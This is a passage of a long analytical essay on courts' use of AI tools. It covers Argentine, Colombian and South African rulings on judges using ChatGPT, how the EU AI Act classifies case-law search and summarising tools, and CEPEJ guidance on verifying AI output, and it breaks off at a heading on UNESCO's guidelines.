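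Estefanía also looked for similar cases. She found lawyers who had cited invented decisions, and the withdrawn New Jersey opinion, but no judge who had used a chatbot to develop the reasons for a ruling, though she acknowledged that such a case might exist. She searched conscientiously but missed T-323, a 14-month-old decision about such a judge. It does not bind an Argentine court, but it was probably the closest case anywhere.

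The annulment meant a new trial before a different judge, not an acquittal. At the new trial, the prosecution could not show the footage it had failed to play at the first, and the defendant could not receive a longer sentence if convicted again. The chamber left the rest of the appeal undecided and sent the file to the Superior Tribunal so that the tribunal could investigate the trial judge.

The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut reversed the annulment on March 13, 2026, after the prosecutors challenged it (*Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*). It sent the appeal back to a chamber of different judges, who must decide the grounds the first chamber had left open. The conviction therefore stands unless they overturn it.

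Under Chubut's code of criminal procedure, a court may annul a ruling only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The Superior Tribunal found neither, and held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, not how he arrived at them. Deliberation is secret, and a judge need not account for the materials he used or discarded. The AI directives still bind judges, but a breach does not by itself void a ruling.

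The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut insisted that human control must be real, critical and completed before the judge issues the ruling. But the parties can hardly enforce this duty, because a defendant who suspects that there was no such control must still find a defect in the stated reasons or prove harm. The tribunal also did not discuss the footage that nobody had played. That error may yet matter, because the defence had complained that the prosecution never showed the video.

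The other route is discipline. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* records that the Superior Tribunal opened an ethics investigation, though the tribunal does not appear to have published an outcome. The database identifies the tool as ChatGPT, but the chamber did not claim to know which tool was used.

Another Argentine court, a criminal appeal court in Morón, Buenos Aires province, has since taken a similar approach to a lawyer's use of AI. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the court found parts of a chatbot exchange in the lawyer's appeal. It held that AI use is not in itself a ground for nullity, and that the consequences depend on the quality of the arguments and whether anyone was harmed.

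### Assistant or last verifier in South Africa

In *FJL v TGO*, Judge Ingrid Opperman of South Africa's High Court distinguished AI that assists a judge from AI that acts as a "decision-maker or verifier of last instance". In the passage, quoted by the South African technology news site ITWeb, she added that responsibility for accuracy "in all respects rests with the author". Vanessa Manson, an attorney who discussed the case with ITWeb, takes this to mean that AI may summarise, research, edit and draft if the judge checks its work.

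The words "verifier of last instance" cover a risk that a ban on delegating decisions misses, which is that a judge could make every decision herself but rely only on a chatbot to check her citations. Another South African case, *Mavundla v MEC* (January 2025), shows why that is unsafe. Lawyers had cited nine cases, of which only two existed. Judge Bezuidenhout typed the citation of a doubtful one into ChatGPT, which wrongly indicated that the case existed and was relevant. Under Opperman's distinction, software may run a first check on citations, but a person has to do the last one by opening the case.

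The passage has limited authority. A High Court judgment does not bind South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal or its Constitutional Court. Even for other High Court judges, the passage is only dicta unless the outcome of the case depended on it. It is also not a rule of the judiciary as a whole, which was still finalising a draft AI policy in 2026.

In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, a judge disclosed using AI as an assistant. A borrower claimed that his bank had not credited some of his payments on a Mercedes. Judge Wentzel-Thompson had ChatGPT reconcile his payment records with the bank's ledger, and wrote, "I have interrogated this reconciliation and am satisfied that it is accurate." That sentence does not explain what the judge checked, but anyone with both sets of records can repeat the exercise, and a missing payment will leave the totals unequal. A synthesis of precedents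 has no totals to compare, so a missing case cannot be detected this way.

### What counts as proof that a judge reviewed the output

Colombia's Constitutional Court and the Superior Tribunal of Chubut, Argentina, both upheld rulings in which judges had used AI badly, but they disagreed about what a reviewing court may investigate. The Colombian Court took testimony from the judge and put its own questions to ChatGPT. The Superior Tribunal treated such inquiries as an intrusion into the judge's deliberation and examined only the written reasons.

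The Colombian Court inferred from the order of the ruling that the judge had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because a judge who had consulted ChatGPT first could still have put its answers last. His testimony was more direct, but he was the person with the most to lose. A draft saved before the first prompt would have been much better proof. The municipal judge had already reached the same result, which supports the judge's account because he had a reasoned decision in front of him before he asked ChatGPT anything. The student experiments on forming a view before using AI are relevant to whether that order improves the work, but they cannot help a court establish which order a judge followed.

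Disclosure proves that a judge used AI and lets others check the output, but it doesn't prove that the judge checked it. The Colombian judge printed his questions and the full answers and stated that he had corroborated them, yet one answer cited the wrong law. His openness also exposed him to criticism that a silent judge would have escaped. Estefanía admitted that her chamber would never have discovered the Esquel judge's AI use without the stray line. A disclosure rule that nobody can enforce will mostly reveal AI use by conscientious judges. Since the Superior Tribunal's decision, a judge in Chubut who conceals AI use risks discipline if caught, but the concealment alone gives the parties no ground for annulment.

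Traces of a chatbot in a judgment identify only careless users, and their absence proves nothing because anyone can delete them. The line in the Esquel judgment proves that the judge signed a page he had not read closely, but it does not show how much of the ruling a chatbot wrote or whether the legal analysis is wrong. Factual errors are better evidence of inadequate checking. The wrong statute in Colombia and the unplayed footage in Esquel each show that nobody effectively checked a particular sentence against its source, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

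Independent reasons are the best of these kinds of evidence, and the Esquel chamber looked for them in the spoken verdict and did not find them. But a judge can also take a conclusion from a chatbot and then produce good reasons for it, by finding supporting statutes and precedents or having the chatbot find them. Under the Superior Tribunal's approach this would not matter much, because the parties can attack a bad reason whoever wrote it. Judges have also long drafted their reasons after making up their minds.

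That answer is fairly convincing for errors visible on the page, such as a dissent attributed to the majority, but much less so for omissions. A judge's reasons can be entirely her own and still rest on an incomplete search. Someone would need to see what the judge asked and what the tool returned to learn where the omission arose.

Arthur Goldstuck, managing director of the South African firm World Wide Worx, told ITWeb that judges who use AI to help resolve a dispute about evidence should keep such a record, including the model they used and the checks they performed. The Superior Tribunal's concern for the secrecy of deliberation is a good reason not to give the parties every exchange between a judge and a chatbot, which might include her first impressions of a witness, but a weaker reason to withhold a case-law search. A court could release the search terms, the decisions the tool returned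 and the ones the judge opened without revealing much about how she weighed them. The losing party could then run a second search and show the appeal court any decision missing from the first.

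## The EU AI Act and the line between search and legal interpretation

The courts in Colombia and Argentina examined judges' use of chatbots only after the judges had ruled. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places duties in advance on organisations that build or use AI systems. Its most detailed duties, including human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. A court that buys a case-law tool therefore needs to know whether the tool is high-risk, which depends largely on whether the tool only searches for law or also interprets it.

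### Point 8(a) and the four exemptions

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 8(a) covers AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers systems that arbitrators and similar bodies use in the same way, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Recital 61, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It excludes purely administrative work that does not affect individual cases, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category.

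Point 8(a) does not cover tools for the parties' lawyers, because lawyers do not act on the court's behalf. The same research product can therefore be high-risk if a vendor designs it for judges but not if the vendor designs it for law firms, even though the product's mistakes can still reach the judge through a firm's brief.

A system that falls within point 8(a) can still avoid the high-risk rules under Article 6(3). Its provider, usually the company that developed it, has to show that the system does one of four things:

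- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the style of a finished draft;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

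No exemption applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate traits such as their performance or behaviour. A case-law tool that analysed how individual judges tend to rule might therefore lose its exemption.

The European Commission set out its reading of these provisions on 19 May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). No final version appears to have followed. *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the Commission's help site for the Act, still calls the text a draft, as does EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a paper of 3 September on the election rules. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a note by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that there is no formal timetable for adoption. The general part of the text, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on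 the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Court of Justice could disagree with the European Commission on at least two points. Point 8(a) uses the word "and" to join researching and interpreting the law to applying it. In paragraph 418 of the draft, the Commission treats these as alternatives, so a tool that helps with either is covered. A vendor might argue that the Act covers only tools that help with both. In paragraph 421, the Commission is more lenient than the Act's wording suggests. It excludes the mere retrieval of information, and therefore most advanced search tools, although finding cases is a large part of what lawyers mean by researching the law.

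### One summariser in three deployments

Suppose a supreme court rules that a tenant may withhold part of the rent because of damp, but only after giving the landlord written notice. A company's AI tool summarises the ruling in five lines and leaves out the notice requirement. Courts could use this tool in three ways, and the Commission's examples classify them differently, although the summary contains the same error each time.

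In the first deployment, the tool is part of a public database of national case law. The public and court staff search the database by keyword or in ordinary language, and the tool summarises both the published decisions and the search results. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page that reproduces the draft's examples, accepts that such a system is meant to help judges research and interpret the law. But the Commission considers that the system carries out "only narrow procedural tasks", so the provider can exempt it.

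In the second deployment, a judge enters the facts of a pending case: a tenant's flat has been damp for five months, she has paid half the rent for three of them, and she never wrote to the landlord. The tool picks the precedents that seem relevant and suggests how they apply. The European Commission classifies this system as high-risk and allows it no exemption, because it influences the decision. A tool that selects cases by analysing the facts assists in applying the law, while one that searches by keyword or by a general area of law, such as family maintenance, is a search engine.

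The third deployment is for courts that receive large numbers of similar claims. The tool extracts the facts from each claim and groups claims with similar facts, then searches earlier decisions for similar cases and patterns of reasoning. Finally, it proposes passages for the ruling, based on how the earlier cases ended. Grouping the claims could qualify for an exemption by itself, as a preparatory task. But the European Commission assesses the tool's functions together because their combined outputs may materially influence the ruling, and it classifies the whole configuration as high-risk.

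Paragraphs 75 and 76 of the draft state this as a general rule, so that providers cannot avoid the high-risk requirements by splitting a system into modules that seem harmless on their own. A procedural or preparatory module remains exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence a case. The summariser that was exempt in the public database is therefore part of a high-risk system in the third deployment, even though its code is the same.

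A good reason to treat the third deployment more strictly is that it can repeat one error across many rulings. If a group contains 200 claims about damp, and 30 of the tenants never gave notice, a proposed text that omits the notice condition could produce up to 30 wrong rulings. A judge who misreads the summary in the database makes the mistake one case at a time.

### Whether the line holds for summaries

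In paragraph 422, the European Commission gives examples of tools that go beyond retrieval and are likely to be high-risk. One suggests precedents based on a case's facts, another identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text, and a third provides legal reasoning inferred from several sources. The public database does much of this, since it summarises both individual decisions and search results, which draw on several decisions.

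A system can fall within point 8(a) and still qualify for an exemption, so this is not a direct contradiction. But the database fits the exemption poorly. The European Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly and in light of the Act's requirement that an exempt system not materially influence the outcome. The Commission describes narrow procedural tasks as changing the format, structure or presentation of data, or sorting it into categories. A system that ranks material, or labels it more or less useful, is likely to do more than that. Ordinary-language search usually ranks decisions by how well they match the question.

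Software that restates a holding has to interpret the judgment, because it must decide which conditions belong to the rule. A provider might reply that a summary only changes how the judgment is presented, but that describes software that displays the court's own words or an official headnote.

The Commission's other examples treat summaries differently. It classes a tool that drafts accessible summaries of judgments for the public as an administrative aid, outside point 8(a), although judges can easily end up reading summaries written for the press. It suggests that a transcription tool might fall within point 8(a) if it also summarises the key arguments made at a hearing.

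The best argument for the Commission's line is that it reflects how close a tool's output is to the decision, which paragraph 107 makes the decisive factor for preparatory tasks. The Commission would exempt a system that refers an official handling a benefits claim to the relevant legal provisions, because the system does not analyse the applicant's case. Similarly, a judge who finds the damp ruling in a database still has to work out whether it applies, and may open it to do so, whereas in the second deployment the tool has already suggested that the ruling favours the tenant. Treating every database with summaries as high-risk could also lead some court administrations to remove the summaries because of the cost, and people without lawyers would then lose a free way to navigate the law.

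Neither argument makes the summary more accurate. A judge who reads only the five-line summary will miss the notice condition in any of the three deployments. The Commission also rules out a separate assessment of how much risk an exempt system poses, so a summariser can qualify on the same terms whether it drops a condition from one ruling in four or one in a thousand.

Ordinary-language search also blurs the boundary between the first two deployments. If the judge typed the tenant's story into the database's search box, the software would be selecting precedents from the facts. Under the draft, the classification follows the purpose that the provider defines, and how a judge uses the system is not decisive. But Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, a law firm's summary, notes that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough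 if the provider's marketing in effect promotes them. A vendor that shows judges how to paste in a statement of facts would struggle to call its product a general search engine. The classification is much less clear for a database that simply accepts whatever the judge types.

The line between search and legal interpretation therefore works for keyword search and for tools that propose text for a ruling, but it is a poor guide to the risk of generated summaries. A line between displaying a court's own words and generating a new statement of the legal rule would match the risk more closely, but it would also make many public databases high-risk, which the Commission presumably wants to avoid.

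Another gap concerns tools that check a judge's work. The European Commission exempts a system that compares a finished draft judgment with the case file and points out factual questions the draft does not address. The Commission gives no matching example for precedents. Software that listed relevant rulings missing from a draft would help with the completeness check, which human reviewers find hardest. But it would also suggest precedents based on a case's facts, which is one of the signs of interpretation in paragraph 422. The provider could argue that the software only improves completed work. An example about precedents in the final guidelines could settle the question.

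### A human reviewer does not change the classification

The European Commission states in paragraphs 70 and 71 that a provider cannot exempt its system by requiring a judge to approve every output. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. Oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk classification. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to completed work, but adding a reviewer does not make the task any of these.

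The draft gives the example of software that sorts incoming claims by type. The provider can exempt the software if it only identifies the type of case, such as contract or inheritance. If it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, and that recommendation goes beyond purely technical checks, the provider cannot exempt it, even if court staff review the recommendation.

Under the GDPR, by contrast, meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22. If the AI Act followed the same approach, point 8(a) would cover very little, since a judge has to approve every ruling. Under the Commission's reading, a provider cannot cite the human reviewer as a reason to skip the Act's requirements, which also partly answers Green's objection that officials use such reviewers to legitimise flawed tools.

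The draft describes adequate review in most detail under the exemption for pattern detection. There, the European Commission wants review to be "meaningful and comprehensive" and to consider what the person took into account in the original assessment. The system must explain a discrepancy as well as flag it. This standard is close to substantive review, but it applies only to systems that compare completed decisions with earlier ones.

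### Which duties fall on providers and courts

The Act divides most duties between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to providers that put systems on the EU market even if they are established elsewhere. An American legal publisher selling to a French court is therefore covered.

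A court can be both provider and deployer. The legal blog post *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that an organisation that has a system developed for it is generally a provider, and that one that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can also become a provider. A court administration that set up Microsoft Copilot to choose precedents based on the facts of a case might therefore have to document the system, assess whether it complies with the Act and register it. If a judge did this on her own initiative, it is unclear whether she or the court would be the provider.

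The court may also get little help from the company that made the tool. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Makers of general chatbots have an obvious reason to include such a clause, since it frees them from this duty.

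Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists, in general terms, five things that the people responsible for oversight must be able to do. The table applies these to a tool that selects and summarises precedents for a judge.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Provider | Court administration | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
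| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | States which courts and years the database covers and how often test summaries dropped a condition | Trains users and collects reports of errors | Knows what the tool cannot find and reports faulty summaries |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Avoids presenting a summary as settled law | Leaves enough time for checking | Opens the decisive rulings even when their summaries look right |
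| Interpret the output correctly | Links each statement to the full passage and marks dissents | Pays for access to full judgments and a citator | Reads the passage and the text around it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Lets the judge work without a proposed text | Sets no target that depends on accepting the tool's text | Rejects the output when the sources do not support it |
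| Intervene in the system or stop it | Builds in a way to stop it safely | Names someone who can switch it off for the whole court | Stops using it when it malfunctions |

A judge is already free to disregard a summary, but she needs the original judgments to know when she should, and none of the five items in Article 14 expressly requires the provider to supply them. A vendor could claim to comply by showing a warning about automation bias next to a button for dismissing the output. A court could reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that a judge cannot effectively oversee a summary without its source. The experiments with human reviewers provide more support for links to exact passages than for warnings. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification systems.

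The Act does not specify what "effective" means for legal research. Harmonised standards, technical documents that providers can follow to be presumed compliant, should eventually give more detail. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated since publication, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, had come out by October 2026. Outside assessors will not supply that detail for courts either, because the provider of a case-law tool assesses its own product. The European Union notes in the Omnibus that, under Annex III, the procedure for appointing outside assessors currently concerns only biometric systems.

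Articles 13 and 15 also require providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act does not prescribe a measure for case-law tools, so a provider could report how many summaries contain a false statement but not how many leave out a condition. A court should ask for the second figure separately, along with the share of controlling cases that the search misses.

Article 26 requires a court, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A court assistant who cannot distinguish a holding from dicta is not competent to approve a summary of a precedent, and a clerk who cannot send a summary back lacks authority. Article 26 does not mention time, but a court could reasonably treat time as part of the support it owes, because someone with only four minutes per file could not properly use their competence,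 training or authority.

The court must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers. It must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. It must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Many appeals last longer than that, so a court should keep the logs until the case is over. The Act does not specifically require a case-law tool's log to show which decisions a search returned, so the court would have to include this requirement in the contract.

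Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems under Annex III. The court has to describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the system;
- who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they could suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the court will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

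The court then notifies the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. An assessment could formally comply by stating that judges review all output, but it would be much more useful if it reported how many planted errors the court's reviewers caught in a trial. The European Union has simplified the task by letting deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessments. However, those assessments concern personal data. A summary that omits the notice condition can harm a tenant without containing any data about her, so the court would have to add that risk itself.

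### What remains for exempted systems

Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not apply to the public database if its provider correctly claims the exemption. The provider must still write an assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission expects the assessment to cover the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people, but does not ask for anything about the accuracy of the summaries.

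The European Union kept the registration duty in the Omnibus, but providers no longer have to summarise the grounds for the exemption or list the countries where the system is available. A lawyer can still learn from the register which exemption a provider has claimed, but not why. Market surveillance authorities can request the provider's full assessment, order the provider to bring a wrongly classified system into compliance, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

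Some search tools may not appear in the register. Paragraph 421 places advanced search tools outside point 8(a) in general, while the database example places one inside and then exempts it. Only a tool exempted in this way must be documented and registered. The final guidelines should make clear when a search tool needs an exemption, because a court cannot otherwise know whether a tool missing from the register should have been there.

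The European Commission encourages deployers to look up exempted systems in the register before they buy. If a database generates summaries, the court should also ask the provider for the test results it would expect for a high-risk system. The judge has a duty to check her sources whether or not the system is classified as high-risk.

### Judicial independence

A regulator that supervised judges' research tools could also end up supervising the judges. Article 74 therefore requires member states to give this task to their data protection authority or to a body that meets similar conditions of independence. The supervising authority must not affect judicial independence or interfere with judges' work on cases. It could order a company to fix a summariser that omits conditions from its summaries, but it could not reopen rulings that relied on those summaries, so the losing parties would still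 have to appeal.

The people who run a court's technology may pose a more immediate risk, particularly when they work for a justice ministry. Whoever chooses the database, the order of the results and the passages the tool proposes can influence many rulings without instructing any judge. The power to disregard the output protects a judge only if she can realistically use it. If accepting the proposed text takes two minutes and rejecting it means an hour of drafting and a written explanation, the administration has put pressure on her decision, even though she remains formally free.

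The court administration needs information about errors to meet its monitoring duties under Article 26, but detailed logs could expose a judge's deliberations to administrators. The Act does not specify who inside a court may read these logs. A court could let judges control the detailed logs and give administrators only counts of errors and rejected outputs.

### When the rules apply

The duties for high-risk systems under Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the Omnibus, the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The delay covers the classification rules and Articles 14, 26 and 27. It also covers the provider's duty to document its assessment that a system is exempt, and the duty to register an exempted system depends on that assessment.

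A high-risk system already in use by 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Assuming that courts count as public authorities here, a tool that a court introduces in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years without meeting the requirements. Replacing its language model would arguably count as a significant change, but the Omnibus does not settle that.

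Some of the Act already applies. Since February 2025, it has made providers and deployers responsible for their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge needed to use these systems sensibly. The European Union softened this duty in the Omnibus, so organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A court that ran one training course could probably claim to comply, whether or not its judges could then spot a legal condition missing from an AI summary.

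The GDPR, the right to a fair trial and national procedural law still apply, but none sets out how to test a case-law tool. A court that buys one before December 2027 can write the missing terms into its contract, including links to full judgments, a log of the decisions each search returned, and the right to test the summaries with its own judges before paying.

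## The Council of Europe and UNESCO guidelines for courts

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and they do not cover courts outside the European Union. Meanwhile, courts can use two sets of international guidelines from December 2025, one from CEPEJ, a Council of Europe commission, and the other from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Neither binds a court by itself. The CEPEJ guidelines have more detailed rules on precedents, but a judge who followed them exactly might spend longer on a question with an AI tool than without one.

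### Case-law tools in three phases

CEPEJ advises court administrations to start from a problem and then look for the least risky solution, conventional or new. It lists difficulty finding case law as one such problem. A better search engine, or more staff to write headnotes, might solve that without a language model.

If an administration still wants generative AI, it should introduce it in phases. The first covers administrative work, such as extracting names and dates from documents. In the second, the administration can build repositories of case law organised by type of case and subject. A tool works on the precedents for a particular dispute only in the third phase, when it analyses the claim and the response, suggests related case law and writes structured summaries of judgments. Towards the end of that phase, it may also propose draft rulings that incorporate the case law in highly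 standardised procedures with settled precedents. The administration needs a positive evaluation of the earlier phases before it starts the third. It must also approve each stage within the third phase separately and have a plan for going back.

This order is more cautious about summaries than the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, which would exempt a public database that summarises rulings. Its weak point is the second phase, because a repository that files each decision under a single heading can hide a case like *Carpenter* before any tool has written a summary. For this phase, CEPEJ recommends comparing efficiency with and without the tool, looking for bias in decisions and analysing how people use the tool. None of these tests would reveal a misfiled case. CEPEJ also wants courts to evaluate accuracy rigorously before they move to more sensitive functions, but it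 does not define accuracy for a case-law tool, so a court would have to add its own test of recall.

The suggested pilots have a similar limit. They cover payment orders, small claims, standardised fines and uncontroversial labour claims, all decided on documentary evidence alone. Mistakes in such cases usually do less harm, which is a good reason to start there. But these cases rarely depend on a disputed precedent, so a successful pilot would be weak evidence that the tool can find the controlling case in a difficult appeal. Many are also uncontested, like the debt cases in Los Angeles, so a lack of complaints may only mean that nobody checked for mistakes.

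CEPEJ also lists work that courts should not entrust to AI, including resolving novel questions of interpretation and analysing whether a law is constitutional. In matters that affect fundamental rights, children or personal liberty, it limits generative AI to "technical support functions". The Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT whether courts should grant an autistic child's claim went well beyond that. CEPEJ does not say whether a case-law search is technical support, so it is less clear whether a judge with six hours of cell-site records may use AI to search for *Chatrie*.

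Administrations will have trouble producing the positive evaluation that the third phase requires. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 digital tools for the justice system, most of them European. Of the 51 added in 2025, 33 support decisions, a category that includes systems for summarising texts. Yet countries have no systematic way of collecting data on what the tools achieve. According to the report, AI reportedly speeds up legal work, but there is no evidence so far that it makes decisions more accurate. An administration that wants to move on to case-specific research must therefore measure the results itself.

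### What a judge must check

Paragraph 20 of the guidelines requires judges to verify that a summary "faithfully matches the original". This covers false statements and omissions, such as the missing seven days in *Carpenter*. Under paragraph 56, judges should also understand the system's limits and thoroughly review all its output before using it in a decision.

In paragraph 44, CEPEJ wants judges to evaluate every result rigorously and to be critical, "even dissenting", towards some of the system's proposals. Experiments on automation bias give little reason to think that such advice works on its own. It would be more useful as a specific task, such as reading the summary as opposing counsel would and searching the opinion for a sentence that shows the summary is too broad.

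Paragraph 47 of the guidelines comes closest to addressing the problem of missing cases. It describes a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by a system's apparent accuracy may stop consulting the original case-law databases and the underlying documents. A judge who carefully checks every summary can still be in this bubble if she opens only the cases the tool has listed. CEPEJ treats this as a matter for training and does not tell judges to run a second search in each case. A court could require one search outside the tool whenever the parties dispute a point of law.

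*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the rules on AI in New York's courts, where Williams works. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot satisfy the duty to verify, even in principle, because a reviewer can find a missing authority only by redoing the work. That goes too far when the summary omits a condition, since a reviewer can find the omission by reading the opinion, although the summary was meant to make that unnecessary.

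### What courts must provide

CEPEJ recommends that systems validate legal citations automatically, use only certified official sources and warn the user about content they cannot verify. These safeguards mainly address whether cited authorities exist, so they would not have caught the reversed outcomes in the New Jersey opinion. CEPEJ also recommends that a system should be able to indicate the specific source of each statement it generates, which is more useful for checking whether the source supports the statement.

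The same paragraph also recommends using only models that reveal their internal decision-making. Taken literally, this would rule out today's large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Copilot, which many of the states in CEPEJ's survey reported using. Colombia's Constitutional Court set a similar standard for judges, which they cannot meet.

Administrations should also arrange regular, independent audits and keep detailed logs of user inputs, system outputs and errors. CEPEJ does not specify what auditors should count, so a court would itself have to ask for the rates of dropped conditions and missed cases. Logs could supply the record that was missing in Colombia and Argentina.

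The parties have a right to know which elements of a ruling involved AI assistance. A court could satisfy this right with a line saying that the judge used AI for research, but the losing side would need the list of results to find out what the search missed.

In June 2026 CEPEJ followed up its advice on training with the *Model Technology Curriculum for Judges* (2026). The curriculum has separate programmes on basic technology, data security, AI and court management, and recommends learning by experience alongside lectures. A suitable exercise would be to find errors planted in case summaries.

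### The right to ignore the tool

Under paragraphs 57 and 58, judges may opt out of receiving AI suggestions, and no AI output may bind them. They also do not have to justify departing from an output.

The last rule protects judicial independence by keeping it as easy for judges to reject a suggested precedent as to accept it. If judges had to write a page to reject a suggestion but could accept one without comment, then over thousands of cases the tool's suggestions would gain some of the force of precedent. A higher court's ruling has that force because judges heard argument and gave reasons for it, and suggestions from software that an administration bought lack that basis. Written justifications would also let court presidents see which judges often disagree with the tool, and the presidents might use this information when deciding on promotions.

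Under the rule, judges have the same duty to give reasons to the parties. If a lawyer cites *Chatrie*, the judge must address it whether or not the tool listed it. If she ignores a relevant case that the tool did list, an appeal court can reverse her for overlooking the case, but the tool's listing of it does not strengthen the appeal.

A court that never asks judges why they reject suggestions loses its best information about the tool's errors. It could recover some of this information by letting judges submit optional, anonymous reports, and auditors could look for the rest by checking a random sample of outputs.

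These protections are hard to reconcile with paragraph 43, where CEPEJ states that judges should not have to do anything to activate the system and that procedural law should determine its use in advance. If a list of precedents appears as soon as the judge opens the file, she may read the first suggestion before she can opt out, and she cannot easily forget it. To reconcile the rules, the law could decide in which cases the tool runs, and each judge could choose in advance whether to see its results.

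### How much time full verification leaves

*Caveat Lector* (2024), an early paper on language models in legal practice, raised the basic objection to duties of this kind. It argues that the resources needed to verify a model's output must be weighed against those needed to write the same content in the traditional way. If a judge has to compare every summary with the full judgment, she still reads everything she read before, and the summaries as well.

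The figures in this rough estimate of the problem's size are all assumptions. A question involves 12 judgments of 8,000 words each. The judge reads carefully at 200 words a minute, so each judgment takes her 40 minutes. She takes two minutes to read a 400-word summary, ten to skim a judgment and 30 to do her own search.

| Method | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No tool: search, then read all 12 judgments | 30 + (12 × 40) | 8 h 30 min |
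| No tool: search, skim all 12, read three in full | 30 + (12 × 10) + (3 × 40) | 4 h 30 min |
| Tool: read the summaries only | 12 × 2 | 24 min |
| Tool: read the summaries and all 12 judgments, run a second search | (12 × 2) + (12 × 40) + 30 | 8 h 54 min |
| Tool: read the summaries and three judgments, run a second search | (12 × 2) + (3 × 40) + 30 | 2 h 54 min |

Full comparison takes 24 minutes longer than working without the tool. Reading only the summaries saves about eight hours, but the judge then does not check them.

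The best reply to the objection is that summaries can direct a judge's reading instead of replacing it. In the last row, the judge uses summaries to choose the three judgments that matter and relies only on what she has read in full. This saves more than five and a half hours compared with reading all 12 judgments from start to finish, but few judges do that. Compared with skimming, it saves 1 hour 36 minutes, or about a third.

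Even this smaller saving depends on the summaries being good enough to identify the right three judgments. A summary that describes *Chatrie* only as a ruling on Google's records might lead a judge with a cell-site case to skip it. She can guard against that by opening the doubtful cases too, but reading two more judgments takes 80 minutes and reduces the saving to 16 minutes.

It is unclear whether the guidelines allow this way of working. Paragraph 56 supports it, because it requires thorough review only of output that a judge incorporates into a decision. Paragraph 20 has no such limit, and the description of the third phase calls for "comprehensive" verification of summaries. The sensible reading is that a judge need not verify a summary she used only to decide what to open. CEPEJ recommends that authorities revise the guidelines periodically, and a revision could make this explicit.

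The American Bar Association already has a more flexible rule for lawyers, advising them to match the amount of checking to the tool and the task, and to check less if earlier tests give them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Williams objects that such a rule needs evidence of how often each tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely people are to catch them. Existing studies measure only how often particular tools failed at one point in time. A court cannot know which summaries are safe to leave unchecked until it has tested its own tool.

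A court could also save time by checking each summary once and sharing it. If an expert spends 42 minutes checking a summary against its judgment, and 50 judges then use the summary, the check takes less than a minute of expert time per judge. Official headnotes already work this way. Ukraine's Supreme Court has a shared database of its legal positions, built with some generative AI, though CEPEJ does not describe how anyone checks the entries. However, any mistake the expert misses is passed on to all 50 judges, and a later ruling can make the summary out of date. Each judge would still need to open the precedents that decide her case.

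The time spent on comparison matters under the guidelines because CEPEJ expects generative AI to bring measurable improvements, including in response times (paragraph 77). If the AI does not, CEPEJ wants courts to be able to return to their previous systems. A court that enforces full comparison may find that its summarising tool does not bring these improvements. If a court reports large time savings, it should explain which checks its judges stopped doing.

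### UNESCO's guidelines and survey

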